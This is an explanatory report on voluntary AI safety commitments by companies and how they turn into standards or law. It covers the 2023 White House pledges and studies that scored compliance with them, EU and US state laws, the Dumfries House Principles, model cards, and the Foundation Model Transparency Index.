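# Voluntary AI Industry Commitments and Their Path to Recognised Standards

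## Company promises, industry standards and official recognition

Voluntary AI industry commitments are public promises by AI companies to do things that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or publishing the results. The most important come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Leading developers made one well-known set of pledges at the White House in 2023. By the time governments met at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had each published or updated a safety policy, as Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

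Some voluntary promises eventually become law. Others lapse when a company's circumstances change, and sometimes outsiders cannot tell when the company stopped keeping them.

### From promise to legal duty

A developer makes a voluntary commitment when it announces, for example, that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The company decides what counts as a test, and it can change its mind.

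If most of an AI developer's rivals adopt the same tests, testing becomes common practice. Even though nobody has required it, it already matters in court, because judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Wildeford points out that a practice doesn't have to be universal to be used this way. After an accident, a developer that had skipped a test most of its competitors ran would have to justify that decision.

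A common practice can still vary widely between companies. For example, two companies may both claim to test for biological risk when one hires specialists for a month and the other runs a multiple-choice test. A written standard specifies which hazards to test for, which method to use and what to record. It becomes an industry standard when enough firms follow it and it is specific enough for an outsider to compare a firm's conduct with it.

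Testing is also a legal duty in Europe. Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the whole market) to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not set out the protocols, so the duty depends on someone having written a good standard.

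The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) breaks any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. A company's promise contains a command, but the company is both regulator and target, and customers, staff and politicians decide what consequences, if any, to impose.

A voluntary industry standard can take decades to become mandatory. The US Toy Industry Association wrote the first toy safety standard in 1976, according to the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in consumer markets. The text later became a formal technical standard, Congress endorsed it, and in 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory.

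### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Self-regulation means that firms in an industry write and apply their own rules. In co-regulation, firms or their associations write the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced, formally distinguished the two. Under it, co-regulation began with a legislative act that set the objectives and entrusted private parties with reaching them. Self-regulation needed no such act and generally implied no official position on the result. The OECD treats the two as points on a continuum, which fits the evidence better because governments often informally advise schemes in which they have no formal role.

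Independent verification is a check of a company's claims by a party that the company does not control and that has enough access to discover if the claims are false. This excludes a consultant whose contract depends on a favourable report, because the company has control over the consultant, and a professor who can read only the company's published summary, because that is too little access.

Government review of a model is not enough to hold its developer accountable either. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a framework under which developers may give the government limited access to certain models before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such review helps officials understand a model, but that accountability also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation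 schemes, so it has an interest in the argument, but political theorists make a similar distinction. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compared six AI governance arrangements and judged the voluntary commitments of frontier developers to have the weakest institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's.

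### Five forms of official recognition

Recognition is any legal or official effect that a regulator, court or statute gives to a privately written practice. It has five main forms, which differ in how far the private text determines what the law requires.

The lightest form of recognition is a mention in official guidance. An agency names a practice as a good one, and firms remain free to ignore it. For example, under the 2003 agreement, the European Commission agreed to tell the Parliament and Council which self-regulation schemes it considered satisfactory. A mention can still matter indirectly. BBB National Programs describes how courts and regulators come to use voluntary guidance as a reference point when judging whether conduct is reasonable. It gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding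 and managing AI risks.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability, or gives it a defence, if it followed a named standard. Texas has had one for AI since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a model behave harmfully). Another is an internal review, provided the firm substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework is not enough unless the firm also finds the violation, although a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance as a defence in itself.

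The EU's presumption of conformity applies before anyone has alleged a violation. It attaches to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then cites in its Official Journal. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, a model that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A code of practice has a lesser status, since the European Commission's *Article 53*, as consolidated in July 2026, lets providers of general-purpose models rely on one to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that uses neither must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. A complete defence like Texas's may protect a single defendant better than a presumption that an authority can rebut, but the presumption has a wider effect because it lets a technical document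 define compliance for a whole market.

A legislature can also require a company to publish its own policy and follow it. California did this in SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature's stated reasons were that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law also forbids materially false statements about a developer's compliance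 with its framework.

Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), studied this strategy in fields such as food safety, and noted that others had called it "enforced self-regulation". Its weakness is that the company chooses the content. A Californian developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft included annual third-party audits of compliance, starting in 2030. Under the enacted section on frameworks, developers need only describe their approach to using third parties.

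Delegation to a supervised private body is the strongest form of official recognition, because the body's rules bind other firms. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Frank-Holzner, 2025) reports that in 2022 FINRA permanently barred 227 people from the industry, suspended 328 and imposed $54.5 million in fines. A broker can appeal from a FINRA hearing panel to FINRA's own appeals council, then to the SEC, then to the federal courts. The process can be slow. *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* (Washington, 2025) describes a broker's case that began in 2015 and was still before a federal appeals court ten years later.

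The US Constitution limits how far the government can delegate regulatory power to private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this limit to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their workers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld an amended law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. A private body must therefore work under an agency with authority over it, but how much authority the agency needs is in dispute. Two federal appeals courts have split over the private regulator of horseracing, whose penalties can take effect before the Federal Trade Commission reviews them. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

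### Why companies make promises and break them

The Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* quotes a government taskforce, which thought that industry would promote self-regulation when it had reasons to, such as wanting a good reputation with customers or fearing legislation. The OECD adds that firms that write their own rules gain influence over the standards that eventually apply to them, and practice in meeting those standards. Common rules can also suit a company that already does what they require and wants its competitors to bear the same cost.

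Keeping a promise takes a company money and time, and the pressure that produced the promise may pass. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that commitment in early 2025, and Wildeford notes that it cited competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but the OECD reports that a government survey of consumers the following year found that the lenders were not fully abiding by them.

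A standard piece of deterrence reasoning makes the trade-off explicit. Let c be the cost of keeping a promise, p the chance that someone discovers a breach, and L the company's loss if they do. Breaking the promise saves c and carries an expected loss of p times L. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

p × L > c

In a hypothetical case, thorough testing costs a developer $20 million, including sales lost to delay, and being caught breaking its promise to test would cost it $500 million. The developer has a financial reason to keep the promise only if p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 20/500, or 4%. If that chance is 3%, the expected loss is $15 million, so the company does better by cheating.

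Independent verification raises p, the chance of discovery. If an auditor with access to the test records raises it to 30%, the expected loss becomes $150 million and cheating is no longer profitable.

Recognition can raise L by adding fines or by denying a legal defence to a firm that commits a breach. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. One such fine would not deter a firm that stood to save $20 million, even if discovery were certain. Most of L would still have to come from lost customers, lawsuits or the prospect of harsher law.

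Copying by rivals can lower c. Suppose that $5 million of the $20 million is the direct cost of testing and $15 million is business lost to competitors that release sooner. If those competitors adopt the same tests, the $15 million shrinks, and if it vanishes, the necessary p falls to 1%. But once everyone else is testing, a company that secretly stops can get ahead of all of them. A company that keeps testing forgoes that gain, which also counts toward c, so copying helps most when someone checks that companies are still testing. Wildeford describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would be better off if all were careful, but each is tempted to defect.

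The formula leaves out a good deal. Managers and engineers may keep a promise because they believe in it. L is a guess, and it depends on whether the public and politicians are paying attention at the time. Outsiders may be unable to prove that a company broke a promise to test "appropriately", which leaves p close to zero however many auditors there are. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Google did, and probably lose less than it would if caught cheating. The formula also covers only whether a company keeps its promise, and a company may faithfully run a test that misses the danger.

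### Trial stage or substitute

People who follow these commitments hold two opposed expectations. One is that voluntary practice is the usual trial stage of regulation. On this view, legislators find it hard to write good rules for a technology that even its makers poorly understand, and a bad rule can block useful products for years. Companies therefore try out practices first, the workable ones spread, and lawmakers then require the remaining companies to adopt them. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later formed the basis of federal rules. The toy standard also went from voluntary to mandatory, and safety frameworks did so much faster in California.

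The opposing view is that voluntary practice delays regulation or takes its place. *Consumer Basics*, by the consumer advocacy group Truth in Advertising, holds that industries turn to self-regulation only when government threatens to act, and then do the minimum needed to placate it. American mobile phone billing partly supports this view. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against unexpectedly high bills. The industry association revised its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold. The code took the rule's place, but customers did get the alerts, and the commission kept a public tally of compliance and reserved the right to act.

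Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a first step but thinks AI may strain the trial-stage model. Aviation had decades to turn practice into rules, while AI regularly goes from random guessing on a task to outperforming people at it within two or three years. Regulators also usually learn from disasters. For example, a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. But a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

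The historical record does not show which outcome is more common. The OECD's case studies contain examples of both, but participants supplied much of the material, nobody independently evaluated most of it, and the selection left out areas where self-regulation had not worked. Individual cases have to be examined on their details. The nine that follow are six from AI practice and policy, a group of older programmes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and two plans from 2026 for auditing and self-regulation. Four questions apply to each:

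- Who wrote the rule? The author decides how precise it is, and so whether anyone could ever prove a breach.
- Who copied it? A practice that rivals share costs each of them less to keep.
- Who checks it, and with what access? The chance of discovering a breach depends on the answer.
- What official recognition did it win? This largely determines what a company loses, in law, by breaking its word.

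## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce a common list of voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

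The administration said it had "secured" the commitments, so their wording was presumably a compromise between what officials wanted and what companies would accept. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a bridge to government action and says an executive order is in preparation. Biden signed that order in October 2023 and Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

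### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the eight commitments made in July under safety, security and trust. Some concern model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

| Commitment | What someone could check | What is too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, inside and outside the company | Whether testing covered each listed risk, such as biological weapons or self-replication | How much testing is enough |
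| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | Whether the company joined a forum for sharing | What it must share, since it promises only to "work toward" sharing |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Whether only staff who need the weights can reach them, and whether a programme exists to detect insider threats | What makes an environment "appropriately secure" |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and includes AI systems | Which flaws it must include |
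| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Whether the marks and a detection tool exist | How "robust" the marks must be |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | Whether each report covers the required topics | Which releases are "significant", and which test results are safe to publish |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Very little | What counts as "empowering" safety teams or "advancing" privacy |
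| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Whether the company supports any such project | How much support is enough |

The sixth commitment is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the report and see if it covers safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing. The third is almost as specific, but only someone with access to a company's systems and staff records could confirm that the company had kept it, and the commitments did not give anyone that access.

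Loose wording also let companies comply with little effort. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report from a year later, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a reward scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably satisfy the fourth commitment. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The first commitment also set no minimum length for testing. According to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week.

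### Which models, and for how long

The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments did not cover the best-known models of the time. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), moved the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

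Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on a capability scale, and a smaller company's best model scores 80. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 90, the September commitments cover it but the July ones do not. If it releases a cheap model that scores 75, neither version applies, however many people use the model. Neither version explains how to measure overall power, so that judgement is left to the developer.

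The September text also qualified the commitments. Companies would attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. These changes made sense for the new signatories, several of which mainly built products on other companies' models. They also gave companies more grounds to explain why they had not fulfilled a commitment.

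In both versions, companies state that they intend the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments have no expiry date, and the clause does not specify which government's regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough. California now requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the EU requires evaluations of the most capable models. A company could argue that those laws have ended its testing commitment, at least in those places. A critic could reply that the company made the pledge to the US government, and that Congress has passed no equivalent law.

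### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined how far the 16 signatories could show that they had kept the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording, with two to seven per commitment. A company earned one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Its overall score was the percentage of the 30 points it earned.

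The researchers used information available by 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports and company policies, and used a search tool based on a language model to find more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments. A company and its critics will probably disagree more often than two researchers working from a common rubric.

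Wang and colleagues report a top score of 83%, for OpenAI, and an average of 52% in their paper published at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The average is 53% in a preprint of the paper. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint and may differ slightly from the published ones.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the July group scored higher because its ordinary business fitted the commitments better. The kind of company does seem to matter more than the date it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and averaged 74%. The ten companies outside the forum averaged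 41%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage of the preprint gives the average as 23%, but 17% fits the paper's own breakdown. Across three indicators, the 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and the two other companies that scored above zero can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

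Content marking had the highest average score, at 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models received full scores because they had no such content to mark. Among the eight companies that made these models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, apart from reports on new models and their red-teaming procedures, and a detailed account of security measures could help someone steal the weights.

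Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this. They answer that the companies made these promises publicly and have said they support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They also note that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that others could reveal more without weakening their defences. This is a good argument for using the scores to measure accountability, but the scores still do not measure compliance. The 17% score means that the public has little evidence of how companies protect their weights, and the actual protection may be better or worse than the score suggests.

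Some scores may be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because a company might have taken the same steps without signing.

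In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. The companies gave more detail on some commitments than on others. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company had tested its Nova models extensively across a range of threats, but gave no results. Schrantz was more specific about content marking, writing that Amazon put invisible watermarks into the output of its image and video generators. Google described its general security framework and a new industry coalition in its answer on model weights, but did not say who could access the weights.

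### Content marking becomes law

The companies promised to develop watermarks, provenance data (a record of where a file came from) or both for AI-generated audio and images. The mark had to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. They also promised tools to check whether a file came from their systems. The commitment covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, and set no deadline for developing one.

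Many of the companies already had a technical standard to follow. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a method for attaching a tamper-evident history to a file. Wang and colleagues report that six of the eight signatories that made audio or image models sat on its steering committee. Lawmakers could therefore require something that large companies already knew how to do.

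Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made them. The White House pledge did not cover text. The duty has applied to newly released systems since 2 August 2026, and an amendment gave systems already on the market a few months longer. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

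California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, is closer to the pledge. Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and mark images, video and audio with hidden data that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The legislature postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, and duties for large online platforms follow in January 2027.

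The pledge came before both laws but did not necessarily cause them. The European Commission had already proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in 2021. Like the White House, legislators also struggled to define a good mark. California requires one that is very hard to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible", which is not much more precise than "robust". However, a court can now decide what the words mean and fine a company that falls short.

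### Broken promises as deception

A public promise can also have legal consequences without a new AI law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

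The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to save them.

The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. Suppose a developer's website says that outside experts test every major model before release, and the developer then releases one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could compare the claim with the facts and argue that customers chose the product partly because of that claim. A promise to "prioritise" research on societal risks would be much harder to check. A promise about the future is also harder to enforce than a description of current practice, because a company may have meant what it said in 2023 and changed its mind later. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company kept making the claim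 after it stopped the outside testing.

The FTC was already active on AI when the commitments appeared, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, over claims that its product was free of racial and gender bias. That case was about how well a product worked, but no court appears to have held an AI developer liable for deception for breaking a pledge to test, secure or report on its models.

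Even a successful case might cost a developer little at first, because the FTC usually obtains an order against a first offender and seeks fines if the company later violates the order. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that makes no specific claim about its testing cannot mislead anyone about it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent statement of this kind is less specific than the 2023 list. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They came out of a meeting King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential talks afterwards. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim of the principles is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to offer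 values and limits that people can judge their choices against.

*Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and calls for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The text beneath the headings is more concrete. For example, if AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about someone's health or a court case, that person should be able to appeal to a human. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) adds that humans must keep the decision to kill, convict or deny someone care or freedom. An outsider could check whether a hospital or court offers an appeal to a human, but the developer that supplied the model often has no control over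 that.

Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement describes people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies as participants who contributed to the principles. It quotes an OpenAI executive welcoming them, which is not a commitment to follow them. Faisal reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories, so "participants" is the safer description.

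Thesis9 reports that the Dumfries House Principles carry no penalties and that no body monitors whether companies live up to them. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it sets deadlines for some of its promises. Researchers could score companies on the 2023 commitments because they knew which companies had signed and could turn the text into 30 indicators. To do the same for the Dumfries House Principles, they would first have to establish which companies had agreed to any of them.

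Supporters see the principles as a starting point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed them, but said engineers would have to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring systems as they change. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement does not assign that work or set a date for it.

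## Model cards and system cards

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model. They could start from an existing template, a standard document for describing AI models that researchers had proposed in 2018. Thousands of developers adopted it, the largest companies expanded it, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since required similar documents.

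### The two-page proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every machine learning model they release. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The proposal was a response to discoveries that commercial systems failed some groups of people far more often than others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that face recognition software could not detect her face. Developers published little about how their models performed for different people, so people discovered such faults only after the products were in use.

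An average score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 30% of 100 darker-skinned faces. It makes 18 plus 30 errors, or 48 in 1,000, so the developer can truthfully advertise accuracy above 95%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older men. They proposed nine sections for a model card and filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

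| Section | What the developer should state | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it, when, which version, what type, under what licence | A 2018 neural network, version 1 |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, but not judging emotion |
| Factors | People, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; skin type and lighting relevant but untested |
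| Metrics | Measures of error, cut-off points, uncertainty | Four error rates, with confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, and why | A public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, or at least the basics | Other photos from the same set |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
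| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests needed | No data on race or skin type |

The breakdown by group showed that when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often if that person was an older man. A second example card covered software that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" therefore calls for a new card with each release.

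Mitchell and colleagues made no one responsible for checking model cards. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They suggested third-party audits as one of several complements to the cards. They also let developers withhold details of proprietary training data.

### How the card grew

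A smile detector performs a single task, whereas a general-purpose chatbot can write software, discuss an illness or help someone plan a crime, and its developer adds filters and other safeguards. Frontier developers therefore began to publish system cards, longer reports that cover both the model and its safeguards and include safety test results. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* lists comparable documents, under several names, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere.

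The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, the current business name of Elon Musk's xAI, is effectively a system card. Fourteen of its 27 pages report tests of coding, engineering, office work and similar skills, and eight cover hacking, biology, jailbreaks, mental health and the model's behaviour. Its contents list has no section comparing results for different groups of people, which was the main purpose of the original proposal for model cards. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is about 40 pages long.

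Developers also disagree about what a card is for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. SpaceXAI says the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail what the model can and cannot do, so that readers know where it is most useful. That purpose is closer to a product sheet's, although the card also contains safety results.

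### Cards with blank sections

Outside the frontier companies, most model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 model repositories there in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then searched each card for keywords to see which sections it contained. Developers had mostly described how they trained the model and left out information that might discourage people from using it.

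| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keyword searches can miss a limitation that the developer described in unusual words, and they do not measure quality. Even the 2% for environmental impact overstates how many developers considered the matter, because software generated about 85% of those sections. Over time, developers became more likely to fill in the training and environmental sections and less likely to fill in the others.

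A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately relative to 92 similar models. Developers therefore had a small commercial reason to write a card, though for a frontier developer most of the work behind a card is the testing it reports.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. More than 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The sample was small and the categories differed from those in the 2022 data, so the two studies do not establish a trend.

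### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence on the large companies comes from an index run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Each company gets one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its flagship model. The items cover the model itself, its use after release, and what went into building it, such as data and computing power. Two researchers score each item separately, and companies can contest the results before publication.

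| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. Companies that filled in the researchers' form disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some evidently already had the information and published it when the researchers asked.

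The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones, often making them stricter, and added 55 new ones. It also scored a different set of companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points. The nine companies that appeared in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to about 49, a drop of roughly 6 points rather than 17. Part of that drop must reflect the stricter questions.

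Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

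The index separates companies that publish a document from companies that put useful information in it. Every company scored in 2025 published a change log and terms of use, and 12 of the 13 published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues observe that good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

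Attention from researchers changed some behaviour. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights, on which the White House signatories had scored lowest, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can answer almost all the questions and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its flagship model was far smaller than the frontier developers' models.

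### Late and missing cards in 2025

The White House promise set no deadline for a report and did not define a "significant" release. Companies soon relied on both gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told TechCrunch that it regarded the release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. It published a card about three weeks after the release.

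In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. That was a defensible reading of the commitment, but OpenAI was deciding for itself whether it had to write a report.

xAI went further in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. It claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported, and did not answer the magazine's questions about whether a card existed. xAI published one the following month.

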